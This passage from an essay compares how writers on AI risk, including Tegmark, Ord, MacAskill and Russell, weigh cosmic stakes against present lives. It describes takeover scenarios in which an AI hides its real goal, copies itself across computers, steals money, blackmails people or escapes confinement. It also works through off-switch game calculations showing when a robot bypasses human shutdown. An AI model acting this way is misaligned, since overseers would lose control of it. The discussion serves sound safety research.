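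Of these authors, Armstrong was the most likely to have cosmic reasons for concern about AI. SciTechDaily describes a paper in which he and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at Oxford, worked out how a civilisation with self-copying machines could settle other galaxies. He also had high hopes for the future, which the title of Danaylov's (2014) interview with him, *Stuart Armstrong*, calls "wonderful" if we survive the existential risks. But in *Smarter Than Us* he summarises his thesis in four claims: human-level machines are plausible, they could become extremely powerful, programming them safely involves hard problems in ethics and mathematics, and nobody yet has the expertise. None of these claims depends on a future beyond Earth, so mentioning one could add only rhetorical effect. A reader who cares only about the next fifty years can accept all four and give money to the same research.

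Critics could accept the stakes and still doubt the remedy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reviewing Armstrong's book in *H+ Magazine*, praised its clarity but said he really doubted that analytical philosophy would save the world. Armstrong answered that he expected more modest things from philosophy, such as dividing the problem into parts, solving some of them, and exposing hidden assumptions in other people's proposals. This position is easier to defend than one that requires solving nearly all of ethics.

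### What future people are worth

In *Here be dragons*, Olle Häggström (2016), a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, wrote about dangerous technology in general. He challenged the common belief that scientific and technological progress will save us and that we should therefore want as much of it as possible. On AI, he mostly followed Bostrom and Omohundro in arguing that a machine might surpass its makers and that its goals need not be ours. Bergström (2016), in a review also called *Here Be Dragons*, explained to Swedish readers that the dragons in the title were existential risks that science might cause or help to prevent.

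Unlike Barrat and Armstrong, Häggström discussed at length how much future people should count. Economists usually discount the future, partly because our descendants will probably be richer than we are, so a given sum of money will matter less to them. But that is no reason to give less weight to their lives. If lives were discounted at 5% a year, preventing one death today would count for more than preventing 17,000 deaths two hundred years from now. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom Part X Summary and Addendum* (2017) called Häggström's book "far too credulous" about futurists and said it had many factual errors, but praised its critical treatment of discounting.

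Häggström wanted much more work on existential risk, yet he was uneasy about where Bostrom's arithmetic might lead. He imagined the head of the CIA telling the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. On Bostrom's 2013 figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, stopping him would save

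10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰

lives in expectation, or ten billion. Germany has about 80 million people. A president who took the sum literally would conclude that it was worth killing every one of them with nuclear weapons.

Leaving other galaxies out of the calculation doesn't help here, because the figure of 10¹⁶ already assumes that everybody stays on Earth. It does help to count only the people alive when the book came out. There were about 7.4 billion of them, and a one-in-a-million risk to them all comes to 7,400 expected deaths, too few to outweigh 80 million. Someone who wants to count future people can instead appeal to limits on what a government may do to innocent people, but then the total no longer settles policy by itself.

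The rest of Häggström's advice doesn't depend on such large numbers. If a line of research might kill people now alive, they have good reason to examine it before it goes ahead. A reader with a person-affecting view would reject more of Häggström's case on climate change than of his case on AI, because some of the worst harm from climate change would fall on people born centuries from now.

In a review, Sandberg describes Häggström's analysis of what the Fermi paradox, the absence of any sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, may tell us about our chances of survival. Perhaps civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they can spread. If so, we should be more worried about ourselves, whether or not a settled galaxy would be worth anything. However, the paradox is weak evidence about AI, because a machine that killed its makers and then took the stars for its own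 use ought to be as easy to see as the makers would have been.

### Tegmark's cosmic chapter

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, devoted a chapter of *Life 3.0* to the cosmos. Tegmark (2017) opens the book with a story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company who build a machine called Prometheus that is exceptionally good at programming AI systems, including itself. They keep it off the internet and use it to earn money from small online jobs, then to make films and inventions, and later to run news channels and choose political candidates, until they run the world. They give up the lucrative market for computer games because games must run on customers' own machines, and they fear Prometheus might use one to escape.

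The danger in that story comes from the people who own the machine. Tegmark later turns to machines that escape. He asks the reader to imagine being the only person over the age of five to survive a disease, and being locked up by the surviving children, who want help. Even a reader who was fond of the children might want to get out, because teaching them to farm through the bars would be very slow. A machine likewise doesn't need to be malicious to resist confinement. If it gets out, its goals matter a great deal. It would have to learn our goals, adopt them, and keep them as it became more intelligent, and nobody knew how to guarantee any of this.

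When the story ends, Tegmark asks readers how they want AI to affect jobs, laws and weapons in the coming decades. A few lines later he says the stakes are "nothing short of the ultimate future of life in our Universe". The book also combines near-term and cosmic questions. It covers employment and autonomous weapons, then takeover, then twelve possible societies, including one in which a machine keeps people as a zookeeper keeps animals, before it reaches "Our Cosmic Endowment".

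*Our Next Billion Years*, an extract on this subject printed in *Discover* magazine, is mostly physics. A shell built around the sun at the distance of Earth's orbit would have about 500 million times Earth's surface area. A small probe could travel ten light-years in twenty years, then spend another ten building a launcher and new probes, extending the frontier at a third of the speed of light. The probe could build an antenna, receive about two gigabytes describing a person's DNA, and incubate a baby for the AI to raise, so it wouldn't need to carry people or even the instructions for making them.

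Tegmark writes that all this is easy "if humans have succeeded in programming the AI with this goal". The settlement of space he hopes for therefore depends on our controlling the machine. But his argument about the difficulty of control, including the example of the locked-up adult and the jailers, doesn't depend on space, so the chapter could be removed without affecting that argument.

*Life 3.0* makes cosmic claims in its first chapter as well as in its cosmic chapter. SuperSummary's study guide to the book calls the cosmic chapter the most speculative, but it also quotes an early passage in which Tegmark explains the title. "Life 3.0" means life that can redesign its own body as well as its own mind, and he says we need it if the universe is to "fulfill its potential and wake up fully". This is a reason to want such life, but it has no bearing on whether we could control it.

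The cosmic claims affect whether we should build AI at all. Someone who hears only about the risk of losing control may reasonably ask why anyone would take that risk. Tegmark answers that without better technology humanity will certainly go extinct eventually, from an asteroid, a supervolcano or the ageing sun. He thinks life with better technology could flourish for billions of years or die out sooner, and he favours "embracing technology" with caution.

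This is Moravec's argument with the danger from the machines put back in, and it gives little reason to hurry. The natural risk of extinction is about one in ten thousand per century, judging by the lifespan of a typical mammal species. If AI carries a 1% risk, building it would be as dangerous as a hundred centuries of natural risk, and spending two or three centuries on making it safer would be worthwhile. Living people can't wait that long, but they have other reasons to want AI, such as the end of disease and poverty, which Tegmark also mentions. These reasons would still support building it without the cosmic chapter.

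Interviews with Tegmark varied in how much they covered the cosmos. IEEE Spectrum's *Interview Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI Cosmic Apocalypse and Life 3.0* leads with "cosmic destiny", although that was part of Tegmark's own answer when asked why anyone should read the book. His worst case in that interview is that humans die out and machines with no consciousness replace them, which is Good's zombie world again. Mr Porter, a men's fashion retailer with a magazine, lists the physical future of the universe as one of several topics, alongside employment and lawmaking. Neither piece presents the cosmic future as the proof that AI is dangerous.

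### Page, Musk and the speciesist

*Life 3.0* includes an eyewitness account of a late-night argument between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley. Page held that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. He thought that life should spread through the galaxy, that it could do so only in digital form, and that people should let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that those minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who treats other beings as inferior merely for being a different kind.

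Musk has since told the story himself, and accounts differ on the year. The story comes from Musk, who was Page's opponent, and from a bystander who shared many of Musk's worries, so it may not represent Page's views fairly.

The accusation is weaker than it sounds. Even if Musk had agreed that a conscious machine matters exactly as much as a person, every living human and every machine would have an equal claim not to be pushed aside, and that equality would give neither group a right to replace the other. To justify replacement, Page would also have to argue that the machines' future would be so much larger or better than ours that it outweighed those claims. His hopes for the galaxy could supply that premise, but Musk's question didn't depend on any view about the galaxy.

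## Humanity's long-term potential in The Precipice and What We Owe the Future

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), gave the long-term future as their main reason for worrying about AI. Both are Oxford philosophers who helped found effective altruism. Their books cover many dangers and treat AI as one of the most serious. But Ord and MacAskill describe the loss from a machine takeover differently, and a reader who doesn't share their concern for distant generations can accept more of Ord's argument than of MacAskill's.

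### What Ord means by potential

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He used "potential" to mean all the futures still open to us, including those that need technology nobody has invented yet. This potential can be destroyed by human extinction, by an unrecoverable collapse in which people survive without civilisation, or by an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

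Ord did not mean "humanity" to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, as he explains in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he said he sometimes wrote of humanity "or our rightful heirs". Digital beings would qualify if they could achieve one of the best futures open to us, but not if they had very little value. The test he gave in the interview concerns only what the heirs could achieve, although "rightful" might suggest that heirs who killed us would be excluded.

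### One in ten

Ord put the existential risk from all causes over the next century at 1 in 6. He gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and natural dangers together about 1 in 10,000. He based the AI figure partly on a 20% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives. He described the other 80% as surviving the transition while "being in charge of our future" in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. So his 1 in 10 for AI is the chance that we lose control and the future goes badly, which includes outcomes where people survive.

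Ord's argument for the number takes up thirteen pages, which *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, reprints for sharing with newcomers. He argues that humans control their future because of their mental abilities, and that a more intelligent machine would take over that control unless it obeyed humans or shared their goals. He doubts that it would do either, because human values are hard to put into a reward function and a capable system would hide its real goal. Shulman and Thornley give much the same reasons.

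Ord thinks an AI system could take control without robots, since Hitler and Stalin gained power by using words to get other people to fight. The system might hide copies of itself on thousands of computers, take over millions more, steal money from their owners, and then bribe or blackmail people. Human criminals have done each of these things. Going from the power of a large criminal gang to control of the world is much harder, and Ord admits that this step is more speculative. He suggests that the system might improve its own intelligence, invent weapons or manipulate world leaders. He also calls the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in *The Precipice*, but argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one.

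Ord's argument in these pages doesn't depend on settling space. He says that an AI takeover need not kill everyone, and that we might even get lucky with a decent outcome, though we could equally get a dystopia that lasts forever. He concludes that we should do much more alignment research and develop AI with "due caution". He doesn't argue for abandoning it, partly because AI might protect us from other dangers. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he advised people who cared about the long-term future not to campaign against technological progress, because there were few of them and they would mostly annoy the people they hoped to persuade.

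### Ord's moral grounds without the future

Ord offers five grounds for caring about existential risk: the people alive now, the people who could live later, our debts to the past, humanity's character, and its possible importance in the cosmos. The future moves him most, but he says any one of the five is enough. He was uncomfortable with the technical version of the argument from the future, in which a tiny chance of saving 10³⁰ people outweighs everything else. He found it "a bit like a trick", similar to a proof that zero equals one whose mistake you can't find.

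Ord explains the grounds in the second chapter of *The Precipice*. The first needs very little philosophy. If astronomers found an asteroid with a more than 10% chance of wiping us out later this century, nobody would debate whether to build a deflection system. *Book review*, a post about *The Precipice*, makes the case for the future by imagining Adam taking up motorcycle racing in Eden. If he crashes, billions of later people never exist. That gives Adam an excellent reason to be careful, but he would have reason to protect himself even if he had no descendants.

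The asteroid comparison is slightly unfair, because an asteroid would kill people and Ord's 10% includes AI takeovers that don't. If everyone dies in half of that 10%, the expected toll is 5% of 8 billion people, or 400 million deaths. When Ord was writing, the world spent only tens of millions of dollars on preventing existential catastrophe from AI.

We can also work out how far the risk could fall before this ground stopped supporting more research. Suppose a philanthropist has $1 billion to spend. At the $100 per year of life that Thorstad uses for the best health charities, the money could buy 10 million years of life. If AI killed everyone, people would lose perhaps 40 years each, or 320 billion years in total. AI safety work is therefore the better purchase if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

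10,000,000 ÷ 320,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00003.

The American government faces an easier test. If it values a life at $10 million, it needs to save only 100 of its 340 million citizens in expectation, which requires reducing the risk by about 0.0000003.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the danger $1 billion must remove to match the best health charities | Share it must remove to pass the American test |
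|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | Impossible | 3% |

Nobody knows how much of the risk $1 billion of research would remove. If the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate, though, the research only has to reduce it slightly to be worth the money. A philanthropist who thinks the risk is below about 1 in 10,000 probably has to count the value of future people to justify the spending, while a government could justify it without doing so at much lower levels of risk.

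Ord's explanation of why governments still spend so little on protection also doesn't depend on future generations. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so if it alone paid for protection, it would bear the full cost and receive about a hundredth of the benefit. The United States would receive about a twentieth and China about a fifth, so each country would rather let others pay.

Ord's argument from the past draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Ord recalls telling his parents, after his daughter was born, that he could never repay them. They replied that children don't repay their parents but pass it on. Ten thousand generations have done so, and he thinks that if we failed we would be the worst of them. This argument supports caution even if creating more happy people has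 no value in itself. It doesn't put a number on acceptable risk, but we can compare ourselves to trustees. A trustee would be in serious trouble for taking a 10% risk of losing an entire estate, but probably not for taking a one-in-a-million risk.

The argument from character depends on the future more than it appears to. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is about a fifth of the way through life and thinks only about the next few hours. This is imprudent largely because the adolescent has so much life left. If we ignore humanity's next 800,000 years, most of the charge of impatience disappears. It would still be reckless to accept a 10% risk to everybody's life for profit, but that objection repeats the argument from present people.

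Cosmic significance is the weakest reason to worry about AI in particular. If we are alone in the universe, an asteroid that killed us might leave nobody who could understand the universe or tell right from wrong, but a superintelligence that killed us would presumably understand the universe better than we do. To call our extinction by AI a cosmic loss, Ord has to add that the machine would lack consciousness or moral sense. He doesn't rely heavily on this argument, and The New York Review of Books remarked on his "light touch" with it.

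Ord also answers philosophers with person-affecting views, who think that failing to create future people is no loss. He argues that under most of their theories, we should still protect later generations from an unrecoverable collapse, and that nearly anything that could cause extinction could also cause a collapse. This is a good reply for nuclear war or a pandemic. For AI, its strength depends on how many possible takeovers would leave survivors who could have descendants. If nearly all takeovers would kill everyone, someone with a person-affecting view has to argue for preventing them from the deaths alone, which is reason enough at the level of risk Ord estimates.

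### Why MacAskill moved AI out of the extinction chapter

MacAskill begins What We Owe the Future by asking the reader to imagine living through the life of every person who has ever existed or ever will, one after another. Nearly all of that life lies ahead, so selfishness alone would make you careful with it. A review in The Philosopher points out that this is an allegory and not an argument. The exercise also assumes what the person-affecting view denies, because it treats every unborn person as a later stage of your own life, so that failing to create them means you die early.

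In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that few people who ever live will have as much power as we do to influence the future for the better. One reason is that we are developing technologies that could "lock in bad values or imperil our survival". He discusses AI mainly in relation to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, identified lock-in as the book's main concern apart from the importance of the future itself.

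MacAskill thought it was a mistake to treat AI takeover as simply another way for humanity to go extinct. A pandemic that killed everyone would end civilisation on Earth unless another intelligent species evolved, whereas machines that killed everyone might go on running factories, doing science and settling other stars. Civilisation would then continue under different values, so what mattered for the long term was how good those values were.

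MacAskill judges the long-term importance of an event by multiplying three things: its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world while its effects last), its persistence (how long they last) and its contingency (how unlikely the same thing was to happen anyway). AI could greatly increase persistence. Past tyrannies weakened when rulers died or their successors changed their minds, but software can copy itself exactly. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, an AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could keep backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals had not changed. A dictator wouldn't need this technology from the start. He might hold power for ten years by ordinary means, use those years to secure another twenty, and get the technology within that time.

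A ruler who wants machines to enforce his constitution forever has to give them goals that stay fixed, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. If alignment remains unsolved, his machines may soon stop obeying him and pursue goals of their own. Once they are capable enough, they might work out how to keep those goals fixed.

### Killing everyone and losing the future

MacAskill's treatment of takeover separates two harms that most writers on AI risk combine. Write *N* for the loss to people now alive if everyone dies, *H* for the value of the future that humans would have had, and *M* for the value of the future that machines would have instead. A pandemic that ends civilisation costs *N* + *H*. A takeover that kills everyone costs

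*N* + (*H* − *M*).

For a longtermist, *H* is vastly larger than *N*, so how bad the takeover is depends almost entirely on how *M* compares with *H*. If the machines' future would be worthless, the takeover is as bad as the pandemic. If it would be just as good as ours, the only loss is the deaths. If it would be much better, the calculation favours the takeover. MacAskill does not draw this last conclusion. He thinks we know too little about what is valuable to lock in anyone's values yet, and that ordinary moral rules against killing still apply.

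MacAskill's case for giving AI takeover such high priority therefore also depends on the claim that the machines' civilisation would probably be much worse than ours. The machines might have no feelings, for example, or pursue some pointless goal. Ord needs a similar claim before he can call a takeover existential, given his view of rightful heirs, but he has already argued separately that the deaths of everyone alive would be reason enough to act. Without the long-term future, the number of people at stake, *N*, is the same eight billion in both books. Ord's advice on AI would still follow from his own argument at the level of risk he gives, whereas MacAskill's readers would have to supply much of the argument to replace lock-in.

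How bad lock-in seems also depends on whether one cares about the long-term future. Anyone would hate to live under a dictator who had AI systems to enforce his orders, but a person who cares only about the next fifty years has no reason to think a permanent dictatorship is worse than one that collapses in 2076.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill later went further in this direction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about his move to work on advanced AI at Forethought, he complained that nobody had a vision of how people and AI systems could live together well, and added, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." In August 2025 he launched Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays arguing that we should work on making the future better as well as on surviving.

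In this reasoning, the expected value of the future is the chance that we survive multiplied by the value of the future if we do. Suppose that we have an 80% chance of surviving and that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future perfect would raise it to 80%. The second change would gain far more, although we may have no idea how to bring it about. This result depends on the 10% figure. If survivors would reach 90% of the maximum without special help, making survival certain would gain 18 percentage points and perfecting the future only 8.

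Forethought's suggestions include preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, slowing an intelligence explosion, and deciding what rights AI systems and settlers in space should have. Someone who cares only about people alive today would support the measures against autocracy but would probably find rules for distant star systems less urgent.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, attacks Bostrom's recommendation to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome". It imagines that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% worse at all later times. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *V* the value of the future if we do, with subscript 0 for the world without this government and 1 for the world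 with it. The change in expected value is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *V*₀ + *P*₁ × (*V*₁ − *V*₀) = 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04.

Following Bostrom's rule would mean choosing the government, which is the worse option according to the calculation. People alive today might agree with Bostrom, because the 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among them, and if the loss of freedom came slowly, later generations would bear most of the harm.

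### Defending survival first

Bostrom's rule would still be right if nearly every possible future were either extremely good or almost worthless, because then we could improve our prospects only by avoiding the worthless ones. He has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might improve until it reached something near the best. The Forethought paper objects that an immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care about it, or deliberately avoid finding out. It adds that rival groups might divide up the stars, with some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

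Another defence is that goodness has a ceiling, so any large and happy civilisation comes close to the maximum. The paper objects that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell ten times as big seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is already near the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, and anyone who thinks the worst future has even slightly more than a 1 in 10²² chance should prefer extinction. This argument against survival depends on counting other star systems, so a person who leaves them out doesn't have to accept it.

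Defenders of survival can also make a weaker claim than Bostrom's, that most events capable of locking in a worse future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it might have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. If they are right, cases like the world government, where the permanent loss is only 5%, would be rare, but nobody has good evidence about how rare they are.

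People also agree much more widely that extinction would be bad than about what would make the distant future good. During a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) invited people to discuss questions such as whether any way of increasing the future's value had as much moral support as reducing extinction risk. Preventing dictatorship might come close, but giving legal rights to software would not.

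Ord also makes a case for survival to people who expect the future to be bad. He argues that we should keep humanity going at least until we know more about whether its future is worth having, because our descendants will be wiser and better able to make that choice. This argument works well for asteroids and pandemics. With AI, keeping people alive isn't enough, because descendants who have lost control to machines, or to a ruler who commands the machines, can't act on what they learn.

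## Human preferences and control in Russell's Human Compatible

Our descendants can act on their greater wisdom only if they are still in charge. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how to keep people in charge. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He thinks the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, and he blames this danger on how his own field defines success.

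A book review on the blog Slate Star Codex praises Russell for "sallying into the far future only when absolutely necessary". The "far future" here means superintelligent machines rather than the settlement of the galaxy, so the praise doesn't show whether he relies on cosmic stakes.

### Gorillas and King Midas

The ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged about ten million years ago. Our branch became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions, most of which aren't about gorillas. Russell's gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their power and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Bostrom had used the same animal in the preface to *Superintelligence*. People find it sad that gorillas lost control over their own lives and forests, but not because gorillas might have colonised another galaxy.

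The gorilla comparison shows that a more intelligent species can gain power over a less intelligent one. But gorillas did not design us, whereas people will decide what goals to give their machines. Russell covers this case with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. In one of Russell's modern versions, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It finds a fast chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everybody suffocates.

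Russell traces the Midas problem to what he calls the standard model of AI. On this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives, so engineers specify an objective and build a machine that optimises it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the drawback in 1960, after a program had learned to play checkers far better than the man who wrote it. He warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure they gave it the purpose they really want. The machine can sacrifice anything they left out of its objective, and a more capable machine can sacrifice more.

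Russell thinks social media has already given us a small example of machines changing people to suit their objectives. The algorithms that choose what people see try to maximise clicks. People with extreme political views click more predictably, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more extreme. He blames this mechanism for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a lot to conclude from an argument about incentives, without evidence of how far the algorithms changed anyone's opinions, but the argument does illustrate how a machine could change people in this way.

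When he wrote the book, Russell thought superintelligence was unlikely within a few years, but he also thought it foolish to rely on slow progress. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Forecasts can also be too optimistic, as with fusion power, which optimists have been expecting since the 1950s. An intelligence explosion would leave even less time. In a passage quoted in a review by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Russell warns that "the game would be over" if one happened before we could control slightly superhuman machines.

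### Three principles for an uncertain machine

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes three principles for their designers:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compares Russell's three principles for beneficial machines to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, "but with less naivete". A machine built on these principles would treat a request to deacidify the oceans as incomplete evidence of what people want, so it would have a reason to check with them before choosing a method that used up oxygen in the atmosphere.

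Russell's principles give no weight to the machine's own interests. Moravec and Faggella could regard a civilisation of machines as a success for humanity, but a machine of Russell's design would have a reason to replace people only if people wanted it to. Russell also thinks consciousness makes no difference to the danger. If you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, learning that it will also be conscious doesn't change your prediction.

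### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proves this for a simple case. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell a human its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but doesn't know how good the action would be for her.

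Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +40 to the human with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. If it acts without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 24 − 24 = 0,

which is no better than switching itself off. If it waits, a human who knows what she wants will approve the action when it is worth +40 and switch the robot off when it is worth −60. The expected value is then

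0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24.

So the robot does better by leaving its switch alone. It has no reason to resist being switched off, because a rational human would switch it off only if the action were harmful. In general, the gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases and the expected harm from the bad ones. Here both are 24. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks good and bad outcomes are both possible.

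This result does not depend on the number of future lives. If we multiplied every payoff by eight billion, for an action that would affect everyone alive, or by Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future lives, both sides of the comparison would grow in proportion and the robot would still wait.

### When the robot stops asking

The proof assumes that the human is rational and knows whether the action is good for her, that asking her costs nothing, and that the robot has no other way of finding out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the first assumption. They imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and point out that a responsible designer would not let the child switch the car off.

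We can model the toddler as a human who gives the wrong answer some fraction of the time. The payoffs are still +40 and −60, but the robot may now be more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 50% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
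| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |

A robot that is 99% sure will bypass a human who is wrong more than about once in 67 times. If asking the human reduces the payoff by more than 0.6, the robot will bypass even a human who is never wrong.

Russell's third principle creates a problem for him. The machine learns what people want by watching them, and as its uncertainty shrinks, so does its reason to defer. That may be harmless if it has learned the truth, but a machine that is confident and mistaken will treat our objections as errors. Designers can't solve this by making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide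 for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, works out what the robot will do for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes. The original paper used particular mathematical forms for both, which Wängberg and colleagues call typically unrealistic.

With a superintelligence, the assumption least likely to hold is that the human knows enough to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, gives an example about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant knows whether it has legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while modern code is worth −5 on the old system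 and +5 on the new one.

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve whenever she has the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant with exactly the right goal, serving a perfectly rational human, bypasses her half the time. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer to her less often.

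In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans". That is too strong, as the toddler example had shown three years earlier. The game also starts with a robot that wants what is best for the human. It gives us a reason to want such a machine, but nobody has solved the separate problem of building one.

### The benefits, and the price of comfort

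Russell expects large benefits from AI that stays under control. In the slides for his 2020 lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he compares a journey to Australia in 1800, which would have cost a billion dollars, taken ten years and probably killed the traveller, with one in 2020, which cost a thousand dollars and took a day. He hopes that AI could make everything else cheaper in the same way, from building schools to training surgeons, and give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. According to SuperSummary, he also thinks self-driving cars could cut the 1.2 million annual road deaths by a factor of ten.

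In the book, Russell puts a price on the improvement in living standards. He supposes that world output rises from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion and discounts the future at 5% a year, which gives

(750 − 76) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 13,500

trillion dollars. At that rate, everything after the first century contributes less than 1% of the total. A longtermist would hardly value the future this way.

The cosmos comes up in the first chapter, where Russell recalls giving an audience of mostly retired people five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future in a 2013 talk. One was that we invent faster-than-light travel and "conquer the universe". He ranked superintelligent AI first, partly because it might help with the others. But conquering the universe is only an item on that list, and he doesn't use its loss to explain why losing control of AI would be bad.

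Russell also worries about what would happen to people if the machines worked perfectly. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in the care of a machine that no one still knows how to repair. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what earlier generations knew so that civilisation could continue. If machines can run everything, future generations may not bother to learn, a problem he calls enfeeblement.

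Russell's three principles don't obviously prevent enfeeblement. A machine that gives people what they want may make them comfortable, and they may notice only later that they can't manage without it. This could take several generations, so someone who counts only people now alive has less reason to fear it than someone who wants humankind to continue and remain capable. The risk of enfeeblement is a reason to limit how much we hand over to machines, even obedient ones. Russell's case against fixed objectives doesn't depend on this risk, because the machine in his example that fixes the oceans kills everyone long before people could become dependent on it.

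### Whether unborn people have preferences

Russell wants the machine to satisfy everyone's preferences ("all eight billion of us"), including preferences about anything, however far in the future. A woman's hope that her descendants will live around other stars counts, and so does her neighbour's wish that the stars be left alone. In Bostrom's calculation, an empty galaxy is a loss whether or not anybody minds, while for Russell's machine it is a loss only to the extent that people mind. Similarly, the machine is to protect animals because people care about them.

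It will be harder for the machine to take account of people who haven't been born. A child born in 2060 will have preferences, but she has not yet done anything that could reveal them. King (2020) reports that Russell said in a lecture that behaviour is evidence of what people's preferences are and will become, which suggests that the machine should consider future preferences too. In practice, the machine would have to rely on her grandparents' concern for her and on the likelihood that she will want food and safety like everyone else.

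The hardest cases involve people whose existence depends on what the machine does. Suppose one policy leads to 8 billion people whose preferences are satisfied to level 10, and another leads to 16 billion people at level 6. The second has the higher total, 96 billion against 80 billion, and the first has the higher average. An instruction to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible doesn't settle which policy the machine should choose. If the machine adds up everyone's satisfaction, it adopts the total view, and a powerful enough machine would then have a reason to fill the galaxies with satisfied people. If it counts only people who are alive when it decides, it adopts a person-affecting view.

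Russell acknowledges this problem in his chapter on the complications that humans cause, where he discusses Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion and the film villain Thanos, who kills half of all people on the theory that the rest will be more than twice as happy. He doesn't commit to a theory of population ethics. A machine could perhaps learn how people want such questions settled, but people disagree about that as well.

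When Russell calls a machine "provably beneficial", he means that, on certain assumptions, people can expect to be better off with it than without it. His proof takes the population as given. To cover decisions about how many people there should be, it would need an added view about the unborn, which might be a cosmic one. His argument against fixed objectives needs no such addition, because suffocating everyone alive is terrible on both the total view and the person-affecting view.

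### Russell in 2026

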